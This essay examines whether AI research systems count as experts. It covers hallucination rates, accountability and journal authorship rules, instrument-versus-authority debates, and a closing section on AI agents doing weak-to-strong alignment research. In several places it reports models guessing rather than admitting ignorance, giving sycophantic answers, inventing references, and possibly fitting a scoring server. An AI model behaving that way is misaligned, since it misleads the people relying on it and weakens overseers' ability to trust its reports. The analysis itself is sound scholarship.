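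The sessions also differ from 21 experts because they all use the same model. If 21 people each had a 60% chance of being right about a question with two possible answers, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 83% of the time. But if a misleading paper in the model's training data causes one session to make a mistake, it will probably cause many others to make it too. The more mistakes the sessions share, the less their majority improves on a single session.

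A scientist working with a protein may not need to defer to an AI system at all, because she can measure whether the protein has folded properly. Mathematicians are in an even better position. If one session produced a proof of VP ≠ VNP and another produced a proof of VP = VNP, the proof checker Lean would reject at least one of them (assuming Lean itself had no bug), and the inconsistency would have wasted only some computing time. Instability does much more harm when the listener has to act on what the system says without being able to test it.

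### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

A system that is sometimes wrong can still be safe to rely on if it admits when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 difficult questions with short, exact answers, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models can't look anything up. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

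Another model then grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of a fuel called coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not answering. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined. Correct answers don't appear in the formula. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, and it is not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

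In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At the start of that month, the lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Gemini 4 Carbon also had a net score of 54, which is the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. Together, the two figures imply that out of every 100 questions, it answered about 59 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. A model with the same knowledge but GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would answer about 24 incorrectly. Setting partial answers aside, someone who believed every answer would be right more than nine times in ten with Gemini 4 Carbon and about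 seven times in ten with the hypothetical model.

A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model knows a lot. High rates don't seem to be an inevitable result of how language models work, since the rate varies so much. Jackson and colleagues cite research that attributes high rates to the way developers test models. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model does better by guessing, like a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues measured a rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, but the questions have changed since then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

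The test covers facts that models recall from memory, whereas a research agent can usually look things up. It also doesn't measure whether a system knows when one of its own arguments is weak, which matters more in research. Still, the results are relevant to self-scrutiny, which Croce includes in his list of research abilities. In the same November comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a test of scientific research tasks, and Khanna, Putterman and Song credit it with the main ideas behind their spanning-tree method. A system can apparently be very good at advancing a field and still be poor at recognising what it doesn't know. This did the three computer scientists little harm because they could verify the argument themselves, but people who can't check the model's answers don't have that protection.

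## Does an expert have to answer for mistakes?

People who can't check an expert's work have some protection if the expert must answer for mistakes. A structural engineer whose bridge cracks must explain the calculations, fix the design and perhaps pay damages, which is partly why people who know no engineering are willing to drive over bridges. Nobody can hold an AI research system to account in quite this way. If accountability is part of expertise, such a system might not be an expert, no matter how many theorems it proves.

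"Accountability" can mean giving reasons when challenged, correcting one's errors, or bearing consequences such as losing money, a job or a reputation. The engineer does all three, but a person can do one without the others. A junior employee may lose her job over a decision she never understood well enough to explain, and a tenured professor may explain and correct a bad paper while facing almost no consequences.

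### What current systems can do

AI systems can produce reasons, and a user can question any step of an argument and get an answer within seconds. But the answers may be unreliable, since a model may explain its own successes wrongly, as Chacón Sartori's did, or give in to an objection out of sycophancy. Schaffner and Torgler (2026), in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, point out that AI can generate plausible defences as easily as it generates papers. They suggest judging researchers by how they respond to changed assumptions, contrary evidence or a failed replication.

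A researcher could test an AI system in the same way, telling it in one session that a second laboratory found its protein doesn't bind, and in another that the protein binds twice as tightly as predicted. If the system defends its original explanation equally well both times, its reasons don't depend much on the evidence.

AI systems can also correct errors while they are working, as when an agent revises a proof until Lean accepts it. After publication they depend on people, because an agent that has finished its run can't respond to objections. When OpenAI withdrew or repaired some of its October proofs, the company had to receive the complaints and decide what to do about them, whatever its model contributed to the repairs. A company could start a new agent whenever somebody objects to a paper, but the new agent may repeat the mistake unless the developer retrains the model or gives the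 new agent a record of what went wrong.

Current AI systems don't, in the ordinary sense, bear the consequences of their mistakes. They have no salary or licence to lose, and no legal liability. A developer can withdraw a model and customers can switch to a competitor's, but the developer bears the cost.

### Trust between scientists

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic argument that science depends on trust. He often said that he believed many things without having evidence for them (Almassi, 2007, *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*). He could imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but life is too short to do it for all. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) showed that researchers are in the same position within their own teams. His main example was a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, none of whom had all the evidence for the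 result.

Hardwig concluded that in such a case, either the team knows the result and no individual does, or individuals know it even though trust in their colleagues replaces part of their justification. Either way, the result depends on whether the colleagues are trustworthy.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls this the necessary trust view and finds it convincing. Trust here means more than expecting something to work. A colleague who invents data betrays the rest of the team, while a clock that stops can only disappoint its owner, because betrayal requires someone responsible for their actions. Scientists need this stronger kind of trust because they can't check everything their colleagues do, and because they depend on their colleagues' value judgements, such as how many false alarms to accept for each dangerous side effect caught.

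Ordinary instruments fit this account. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust its designers, who do understand it. Koskinen argues that scientists can't rely on developers in this way for many AI applications, because the applications are *essentially* opaque, a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys meaning that no human being, including the developer, could follow all the steps that matter. In one of her examples, researchers printed a small, psychedelic-looking patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture. A scientist will notice if a classifier mistakes a seagull for a toaster, but she may miss a subtler error, and nobody understands the classifier well enough to promise that it makes none.

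Koskinen considers two versions of the idea that a scientist might answer for an AI system as the human half of a hybrid agent. Some philosophers require the scientist to monitor the system, at least in the background, which the system's opacity prevents. Andy Clark doesn't require monitoring, because people don't monitor their own memory that way either. But even when a claim comes from a colleague's own mind, scientists expect a public justification that others can examine, and an opaque system may not supply one.

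Another response is to rely on the system's record. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists can justifiably use an opaque simulation if tests, past successes and expert knowledge show that it is reliable. Koskinen's main objection is that this leaves out trust and responsibility, but that won't persuade anyone who doubts they are necessary. Hardwig showed that scientists depend on people they can't check, but it doesn't follow that a good enough record could never take the place of trust. Koskinen's point about value judgements is stronger, because a record of accurate results doesn't show whether the system's balance between false alarms and missed dangers is acceptable, or who should answer for it.

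### Who can be an author

Journals have made accountability a formal requirement. In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

- contributing substantially to the design of the work or to its data;
- drafting the paper or revising it critically;
- approving the final version;
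- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

One author must also remain available after publication to respond to criticism. The ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. In January it added a section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* (ICMJE, 2026), which repeats the ban and makes humans ultimately responsible for anything AI helps to produce.

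Other bodies give much the same reason. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, adds that AI tools are not legal entities and so can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. *Nature* announced a ban on AI authors in January 2023, also on the grounds that authorship carries accountability. The preprint server arXiv doesn't allow AI tools as authors either, and holds each human author fully responsible for everything in the paper, however they produced it.

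Authors on arXiv also risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations of papers that don't exist, that they left a model's output unchecked (CERN Courier, 2026). If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv will leave the collaboration to find and punish the culprit rather than suspend everyone. Research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

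These rules exclude AI systems mostly because someone has to answer for mistakes. The *Editors’ Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies*, by a group of journal editors, allows that AI might be able to explain how an article came about, but says that it lacks moral responsibility.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems can't answer for a paper but thinks that many human authors can't either. The statistician on a medical trial may hardly understand the hypothesis, a doctor at one site can't vouch for data from another, and sometimes nobody can vouch for the whole paper. Levy adds that some scientific models have developed over the years in ways that nobody can now reconstruct. This is also awkward for Koskinen, who contrasts opaque AI with instruments that somebody understands.

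Levy sees three options. Journals could drop the accountability requirement, in which case they may have to accept AI authors. They could enforce it strictly and lose a great many human authors. Or they could require authors to answer only for their own part, which would exclude AI systems and change current practice least. The Ethics Blog takes a similar view of the medical editors' rule, but adds that authors who suspect irregularities elsewhere in the study must act on that suspicion.

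That seems a sensible reading, since the rule is about getting questions investigated rather than knowing all the answers. Levy objects that a research coordinator with no part in the research could meet such a weak condition. But the coordinator would still fail the requirement to contribute to the design or the data.

Even among humans, the person who answers for a paper need not have written it. *Authorship without writing* points to senior authors who set a project's scope and vouch for its integrity without writing a word, and argues that using a language model can be similar under certain conditions. In BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), the journal editor Udo Schuklenk calls the worry about "authorless" papers a pseudo-problem and says editors should stop policing how manuscripts are produced. He also mentions authors who submit two or three article-length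 manuscripts a week on a wide range of topics. Someone who signs that many papers probably can't give good reasons for everything in them. The model can at least offer reasons, but only the person who signed can bear the consequences of a mistake.

A journal with these rules couldn't publish Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP with Claude as its only author, though the proof would be just as good under another name. The rules are therefore a poor guide to who has contributed to a field, and they were never meant to determine who is an expert.

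### A conference with AI authors

In October 2025, researchers, mostly at Stanford, held Agents4Science, an online conference for which AI systems had to do most of the research and writing. Every accepted paper had an AI model as its first author, and humans could be co-authors. According to Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), bans on AI authors encourage researchers to hide how much of the work the AI did.

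Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 253 complete submissions. Three language models reviewed each one, human experts reviewed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. In about 56% of the submissions, an automated search could not find one or more cited references. Some of those references may have been real, but several human co-authors also complained that the models invented references or overstated results.

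Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of acceptances. That implies an acceptance rate of about 12%, compared with about 21% for the rest. Human involvement may have improved the papers, or people may have contributed more to projects that already looked promising.

The AI reviewers were an unreliable check. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better on references and reviews.

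The Agents4Science conference provides limited evidence about accountability. According to the organisers' guidance on its website, authors could not reply to reviewers at any stage, so the AI authors never had to defend or revise their papers. Although AI systems were listed as first authors, people did whatever answering there was. The organisers posted a public notice when the search flagged a reference, and human co-authors presented the highlighted papers.

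### Experts whom nobody can hold to account

Since the 1930s a group of mostly French mathematicians has published under the name Nicolas Bourbaki. Nobody can sue or embarrass Bourbaki, because he is not a real person, and by custom the current members keep their membership secret. Yet the books are plainly the work of experts. A defender of accountability can reply that the real mathematicians behind the name have corrected the books in later editions. So the example shows only that a group can answer for its work without any named person doing so, and a company might do the same for its model.

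A better counterexample comes from the internet forum 4chan. In 2011 an anonymous user posted a proof about the fewest episodes a viewer would have to watch to see an anime series in every possible order. Mathematicians took notice years later, and in 2018 three of them wrote the argument up properly, with "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as first author. Nobody could ask the poster to explain or correct anything, and the poster would have faced no consequences for an error. One proof isn't enough to establish expertise, but if the poster turned out to be a professor of combinatorics, no one would say she had stopped being an expert while anonymous.

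Some experts make mistakes under their own names and face little punishment. The statistician Ronald Fisher spent his last years disputing that smoking causes lung cancer, while working as a paid consultant to the tobacco industry. He was badly wrong and suffered little for it, but he was still one of history's greatest experts on statistics.

So bearing consequences doesn't seem to be part of expertise. The *ability* to give reasons and correct errors is closer to it, because someone who could never see what was wrong with a result would lack the self-scrutiny that Croce requires. The 4chan poster presumably had that ability, even though nobody could make her use it.

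The rival view is that accountability is a condition for being relied on in public. A surgeon whose licence expired last night is as skilled as she was yesterday, but a hospital shouldn't let her operate. Watson makes the similar point that experts can lose their authority without losing their competence. Journal rules also make more sense as conditions of this kind. Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* reports that Douglas Portmore, who edits the philosophy journal *Ethics*, wants authors to be able to take moral and legal responsibility for what they submit. That is a reasonable requirement for contributors, and it has nothing to do with how much they know.

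This view fits the cases better, at least on a research-based account. Someone who thinks experts exist to help laypeople has more reason to resist it, because laypeople have to rely on those experts. Uygun Tunç and Tunç, who define experts as reliable informants, would probably resist it too. But they ask for honesty and competence, which a person can have even if nobody can punish her.

### Checking instead of trusting

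If accountability is a condition for public reliance, something else might be able to serve the same purpose. Koskinen herself allows for this, since she agrees with Duede that an opaque system causes no special problem if it only suggests a hypothesis and scientists then justify the hypothesis without it. Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP goes a little beyond this case because Claude also wrote the justification. But the justification is a public text that anyone can check with Lean without knowing how Claude found it.

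People still have to trust the programmers who wrote Lean and the mathematicians who confirm that the formal statement is the right one. But Lean is an ordinary instrument, with a small core that people understand and can repair. The result still depends on trust between people who can be held to account for their mistakes, though it doesn't require trust in the author.

Replication can do something similar for experiments. Once a second laboratory has shown that a protein binds to its target, it hardly matters who or what designed the protein. However, in many fields people rarely replicate results. A ten-year drug trial is very expensive to repeat, and nobody can take new measurements of an epidemic that is over.

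When checks are rare, accountability makes them more effective. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and that referees thoroughly recheck one paper in 20. They will catch about 10 of the errors and miss 190. If authors fear a suspension, and so find and fix half of their errors before submitting, the same rechecking will catch about 5 of the remaining 100 and miss 95. The threat then removes far more errors than the checks do. It can't directly influence a system that has nothing to lose, so it has to influence the person or company that runs the system, and it will only work if they can find the errors.

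Replication is also poor at revealing what an author left out. If a company runs 60 tests of a drug's side effects and reports only the 50 that went well, another laboratory could confirm all 50 without learning about the 10 failures, which are the most important evidence for judging a claim of safety. Lean proofs don't have this weakness, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many failed attempts came before it.

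Schaffner and Torgler would deal with omissions by having researchers record, at the time, consequential choices, rejected alternatives and the points at which a human overruled the machine. AI systems have an advantage here, since their operators can log every experiment a system runs and every message it writes, which no human researcher would tolerate. Anyone who read a complete log would find the ten missing tests. But the operator usually controls the log, so outsiders still need someone to answer for whether it is complete.

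## Are AI research systems better classed as instruments or authorities?

If AI research systems are instruments like microscopes, it is not a defect that they lack beliefs and cannot answer for their mistakes, and the only experts involved are the people who use them. Some philosophers think the systems are closer to epistemic authorities, which are sources better placed to answer a question than the person asking it. The classification matters most when a system contradicts a human expert and someone has to decide what to do.

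### Opaque experts and opaque machines

*Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (Boisseau, 2026) denies that sharing some opacity makes doctors and AI systems alike "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. It rejects the suggestion that, because a patient can reasonably trust a doctor whose reasoning she can't follow, people should trust an accurate AI system in the same way, even though nobody can fully follow what happens inside it.

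The question is difficult partly because "opaque" can mean two things. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), a thesis about how philosophers should reason about AI, gives them separate names. A doctor's reasoning has justificatory opacity for a patient who can't judge whether the evidence supports the diagnosis. An AI system has explanatory opacity because nobody can give a usable account of how it got from the input to the output. The doctor's reasoning is opaque only to some people. Another doctor can ask for her reasons and find a mistake in them, so the patient's trust isn't really blind. No colleague can do the same for a program that takes in a scan and returns only the word "malignant", so it is sensible to test the program on scans where the answer is known, as one would test any other instrument.

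This is a good argument about such programs, but it is weaker against a system that writes out its reasons, as Claude did in its proof that VP ≠ VNP. And if opacity ruled out trust, we couldn't trust people either, since nobody can trace a diagnosis through a doctor's neurons. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, uses similar comparisons to argue that scientists can trust AI-based science without full transparency. The hard cases lie in between, where a system gives plausible reasons for a judgement that nobody can check, and those reasons may have had little to do with how it reached the judgement.

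An opaque system can still be an instrument. Physicists have long used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running a calculation many times with random inputs. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that physicists used some of these even though they were inscrutable in practice. About thirty years ago, Paul Humphreys saw that the same might be true of neural networks.

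In the abstract of her talk *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau also complains that people "unscrupulously" present AI systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses, and in an earlier chapter she asks whether such descriptions are literal or metonymic. Metonymy is naming one thing by another connected with it, as when a newspaper writes that Downing Street has denied a rumour. "The AI diagnosed pneumonia" could similarly mean that a radiologist diagnosed it using a program. That reading requires a human who made the diagnosis, but no human did the proving in Anthropic's proof, so it's hard to see what "Claude proved it" would be short for.

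Classing AI research systems as instruments requires stretching the word. A mercury thermometer works by a fixed physical relation between heat and volume, which somebody understood before building it. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, calls many AI methods "learned measurement instruments" because they get the relation between data and result from training examples. A network trained on forests in Finland to estimate the weight of wood from satellite pictures would also return a figure for Borneo, without any warning that the figure is worthless. Žliobaitė thinks that such methods blur the line between instruments and agents, because they make inferences that scientists used to make themselves, but that accepting this doesn't require attributing strong agency to them.

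### Authority without expertise

Majszak and Sartori think that Boisseau's objections fail and address the wrong claim. In their view, people who compare AI systems with experts are trying to show that a system can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. A student who checks every line of a professor's proof relies on the professor's expertise, since she could never have found the proof herself, but she doesn't take the theorem on the professor's word. Similarly, a mathematician who checks Claude's proof in Lean makes great use of Claude without treating it as an authority.

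Still, Boisseau is also writing about trust, so the distinction alone doesn't answer her argument. It does mean that showing a system understands nothing would establish that it fails Croce's conditions for being an expert, but not that people shouldn't trust it.

It also helps explain how one thing could be both an instrument and an authority. "Instrument" describes what something is for, while "authority", as Croce's example of the grandmother showed, describes a source's relation to a particular person. The same AI system might be an instrument for a mathematician and the best source available to an official who can't check any of what it says. Majszak and Sartori go further, suggesting that such a system could also be an expert.

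### Hauswald's new definition of authority

An epistemic authority is usually defined as someone who tells other people things and is worth listening to because of superior knowledge or ability. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), the philosopher Rico Hauswald considers an argument that this definition excludes language models. The argument is that authorities must know or understand more than novices, that knowing and understanding require beliefs, and that language models have none. Yet users relate to these systems much as novices relate to human authorities. According to *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025), Hauswald sees three ways to resolve this conflict: denying that the systems are authorities, granting that they have beliefs, or changing the definition.

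Hauswald redefines an authority as anything that supplies signs that something is true, where the signs are strong enough that one should adopt the attitude they suggest, such as believing the claim or suspending judgement. On his account, deferring to a source means treating facts about it as such signs. For a language model, the relevant facts are its outputs, which are suitable signs if they are reliably related to the truth.

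This avoids the problem that one can't adopt a source's view if it has no view. A coin is still not an authority, but only because it lands heads as often when the answer is no as when it is yes. Bell argues that a tree's rings would then be an authority on the tree's age, and considers this clearly unacceptable because it reduces authority to reliability.

One might repair the definition by requiring an authority to answer a range of questions that people put to it, which tree rings can't do. A dictionary would meet this requirement, and people do call dictionaries authorities on spelling, although human lexicographers compile them.

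Bell also objects that the new definition doesn't help anyone decide anything. Suppose two AI systems give a layperson conflicting answers. Both may be authorities on Hauswald's definition, but knowing that doesn't help her choose which to believe, and the methods she would use to choose between two human authorities may not work here. New terms can also leave out cases that matter. The philosopher Ori Freiman coined "AI-testimony" for certain outputs that no human was directly involved in producing. Bell imagines a student who has several models write an essay on the fall of the Soviet Union and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor recognizes the fraud but still learns something about Soviet media. Although he learned it from an AI system, it might not count as AI-testimony because the student chose the essay.

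### Indifference to truth

Mizrahi attacks Hauswald's proposal more directly, using Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech by someone who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether it is true. Michael Hicks and colleagues applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024, and Mizrahi argues that if language models are bullshit machines, their outputs can't be reliable signs of truth and don't deserve "epistemic respect". A second argument is that the models can't take responsibility for what they produce. That is a reason for the public to be cautious about relying on them, but it doesn't affect whether their answers are reliable, and Hauswald's definition requires only reliability.

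The first argument depends on whether indifference to truth makes a source unreliable. Hauswald, in the title of a reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asks why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". Cova, in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, gives examples of what he calls "truth-tracking bullshit", which suggests that people can also be indifferent to truth and still reliable. A student who cares only about her grade will still learn to give correct answers if the examiner marks accurately.

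Something similar may be true of language models. Training that rewards proofs only when the proof checker Lean accepts them will push a model towards valid proofs, whether or not it cares about mathematics. Training that rewards answers people like can make it sycophantic instead. If all language models are equally indifferent to truth, indifference can't explain why some guess much more often than others when they don't know a fact. In *Output first*, Wyatt proposes judging models by the quality of their outputs instead, which seems better where someone can measure that quality.

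Indifference to the truth still matters when nobody can check the answer. A researcher who cares about the truth will probably take as much trouble over a question that no one will ever check as over one that a referee will. A student who cares only about her grade has no reason to, so her excellent marks are poor evidence of what she would write if nobody were marking. Likewise, if a model's accuracy comes only from the checks in its training, its record in mathematics may be poor evidence of its judgement on questions without such checks. The record would then be weaker evidence than the same record would be for a conscientious person, though this doesn't show that the model is unreliable on those questions.

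### Reasoning about AI as if it were a person

Bell's own proposal is to keep the human concepts and use them as a model, in the sense in which an engineer uses a model aeroplane. One reasons about an AI system *as if* it were a human informant, without claiming that it is one, and carries the conclusion over only if three conditions hold. Bell adapts them from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse:

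- The human informant and the AI system have observable features in common.
- In the human case, those features produce or justify the property one is interested in, such as being the better source to rely on.
- The AI system has no known difference that would break this connection.

Goldman's advice on choosing between two human experts includes looking at their track records, their interests and biases, and which of them other experts agree with. Bell thinks a layperson can use the same cues when two AI systems conflict, because they bear on whether a source is likely to be right, and an AI system's lack of intentions or sincerity doesn't affect that.

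This is probably too optimistic about track records. People change slowly, so a doctor's record over the past ten years is a good guide to next week. A developer can retrain a model overnight and keep its name, and then some of the record belongs to a different system. Bell lists later training and the possibility of hacking among the ways AI systems differ from people, but doesn't think they matter to this question. Yet they seem to be the sort of difference the third condition is meant to catch. A layperson can still use the track record if they find out which version earned it.

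Bell's worked example is Amber Ross's argument about when people may defer to an opaque system. Ross starts from Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an opaque human expert: laypeople have not done the expert's reasoning, could not do it, and can't assess how the evidence supports the conclusion. For AI, the conditions become that no human or transparent program has done the task on the same scale, that no transparent program practically could, and that nobody can explain the system in the time available. Bell shows that a more literal translation would fail, because if it were enough that nobody *had* done the task, people could defer to a machine on a sum they could easily have checked. When a translation fails in this way, one goes back to the human case to see what the translation left out.

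Bell accepts that the method has limits. It works best for questions about the role a system plays. It can't show, for example, which kinds of training a language model needs before its outputs justify belief, because human informants have nothing comparable. And checking whether the third condition holds requires testing how the system behaves in unfamiliar cases, much as one would test an instrument.

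### A disagreement about a drug trial

Suppose a company is testing a new drug. Of the 400 patients taking it, 12 show signs of liver damage, compared with 4 of the 400 on a placebo. A liver specialist concludes that the drug is responsible. An AI research system concludes that it isn't, because 9 of the 12 patients were treated at two hospitals in a region with an outbreak of hepatitis E, a viral infection of the liver. The manager who must decide whether to stop the trial knows little about livers. What she should do seems to depend on what she takes the system to be:

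| If she treats the system as | Is its answer a second opinion? | What does she do about the disagreement? | Who gets credit if it is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instrument | No, it is evidence for a specialist to interpret | Finds out whether it works on cases like this one | The people who used it |
| An authority, in Hauswald's sense | Yes, if it is reliable enough | Compares its reliability with the specialist's | The definition leaves this open |
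| A human informant, by analogy | Yes, as far as the analogy holds | Compares records, biases and independent support | Unclear, since credit may require a mind |
| An expert | Yes | Has each of them answer the other's argument | The system |

Whether an AI system is called an instrument or an authority makes less difference to how confident someone should be in its answer than one might expect. Suppose the system and a specialist disagree on a yes-or-no question about a risk to patients' livers. On such questions the system is right 90% of the time and the specialist 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Since they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that only the system is right is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that only the specialist is right is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The odds are 9 to 4 in the system's favour, so it has about a 69% chance of being right. That is well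 below 90%, and far too low to justify ignoring the specialist when patients could be harmed.

In practice, the system has probably learned from the same medical literature as the specialist, so they will share some mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they are right, but their disagreement is stronger evidence that the system is right. If both are right 78% of the time, instead of the 72% that independence implies, then only the system is right 12% of the time and only the specialist 2%. When they disagree and one of them is right, the odds are now 6 to 1 that it is the system, a probability of about 86%. This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the system has a mind, but it does depend on the system being right 90% of the time, which the manager may have no good way of knowing.

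In David Christensen's well-known example of peer disagreement, or disagreement between equals, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Each should become much less sure of the answer. If a phone app that made mistakes equally often replaced one friend, the other should become less sure by the same amount. So someone can't dismiss an AI system's conflicting answer just because the system is an instrument.

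People are tempted to dismiss unexpected readings from an instrument. In the early 1980s, NASA's software flagged very low satellite readings of ozone over Antarctica as probable errors. The readings were right, and British scientists working from the ground were the first to announce the ozone hole, in 1985. Calling a system an authority instead tempts people to accept its results without checking them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems may qualify as authorities but warns that uncritical deference is a greater danger with them than with human authorities, partly because AI systems are opaque.

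The labels do affect what the manager does next. If she thinks of the system as a gauge, she may only ask how accurate it usually is, whereas if she treats it as she would an expert, she will look at its argument, which suggests a test. The laboratory can check the 12 patients' stored blood for hepatitis E. If the virus is missing, the system's explanation is wrong, however good its record. She could also show the system the specialist's reply, but a changed answer might only reflect sycophancy, so the blood test is more useful.

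The manager might also want another opinion. Running the same model again would add little, since its runs share many of their mistakes. A human second opinion can have the same weakness. Goldman pointed out that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. Whether she turns to a second specialist or a second model, the manager needs a source that could have noticed a mistake the others missed.

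A hospital or regulator may have another reason for refusing to count the system's answer as an opinion. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only if someone accepts responsibility for them. This seems too strong for belief, since tree rings justify a belief about a tree's age without anyone taking responsibility for them. The claim is more plausible for action, at least when the action could injure other people. If the manager continues the trial because of the system's answer, the patients are entitled to have a person take responsibility for that decision.

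If the blood tests show that the system was right, the manager's team gets the credit on the instrument view, just as Galileo, rather than his telescope, gets the credit for discovering Jupiter's moons. But Galileo worked out that the moving points of light were moons, whereas nobody on the team had thought of hepatitis. *Experts or Authorities?* could credit a hybrid of the person and the system, though here the person's share would be small. It would be most accurate for the team to publish that the system proposed the explanation and the laboratory confirmed it.

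Blame works differently. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) discusses enhancements that let people hand over intellectual work to AI. It argues that researchers who do so are no less responsible for mistakes in the final product, though they may sometimes share the responsibility with the enhancement's designers. If the drug does damage livers after all, the manager can't excuse herself by saying that the system came up with the explanation.

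## What does AI-run alignment research show about judging AI risk?

The manager in the drug trial could settle the disagreement by testing the patients' blood. There is usually no such test for whether a new AI model is dangerous. People can watch how the model behaves in many harmless situations, but they can't put it in charge of a power grid to see what happens. AI companies nevertheless hope that automated alignment researchers, AI systems that propose and test ways to make AI models behave as intended, will do much of the work of making later models safe. Two 2026 Anthropic studies show that such systems can already do some of this work very well. It is less clear what the studies show about whether to trust these systems to judge risk.

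### Recovering a performance gap

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. A strong model that simply copied the weak model's answers would also copy its mistakes. Ideally, the strong model works out what the task is and does it better than the weak model.

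The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The teacher was a small open model and the student was one about eight times as large. Success has a simple measure, the performance gap recovered:

(s − w) / (c − w)

where w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the accuracy the strong model reaches if it learns from the correct answers, and s is the accuracy it reaches with only the weak teacher's help. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm at all.

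Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The score is the share of the gap between the weak teacher's accuracy and the ceiling that the student recovers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the researchers' method would bring the student to 64.6% and the agents' method would bring it to 79.4%.

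In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. The agents ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and sent their results to a server that returned a score. Without the different starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still almost tripled the human score.

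Some of the methods are easy to follow once explained, including one that scored 0.75 and uses an idea Wen and colleagues call "alien". It discarded half of the weak teacher's labels, favouring those that fitted the labels of similar examples, with similarity based on the strong model's internal representations. If the teacher picks the longer reply in one case but the shorter one in nearly every similar case, the odd label is probably a mistake.

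The comparison with people is a bit unfair. The two researchers were adjusting existing methods, and if they worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours in total, compared with 800 for the agents. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts, so some of their success may have come from fitting the particular test.

A better way to judge the agents' methods is to test them in other settings. The best one scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking computer code, which was still double the human baseline. The next best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, apparently because it relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were poor there. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's real training system, and it gained half a point, which was within the noise. That trial is weak evidence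 either way, because it tested only one idea and they suspect they set it up badly.

A more basic limit is that nobody can calculate c without the correct answers. The researchers had them because people had already said which chatbot replies they preferred. But weak-to-strong supervision matters most on questions that people can't answer, where nobody could calculate c. The agents may have found a method that would also work on those questions, but this experiment couldn't test that.

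Anthropic says it chose a problem with a single objective measure because such problems suit automation, and that the result does not indicate that its models are "general-purpose alignment scientists".

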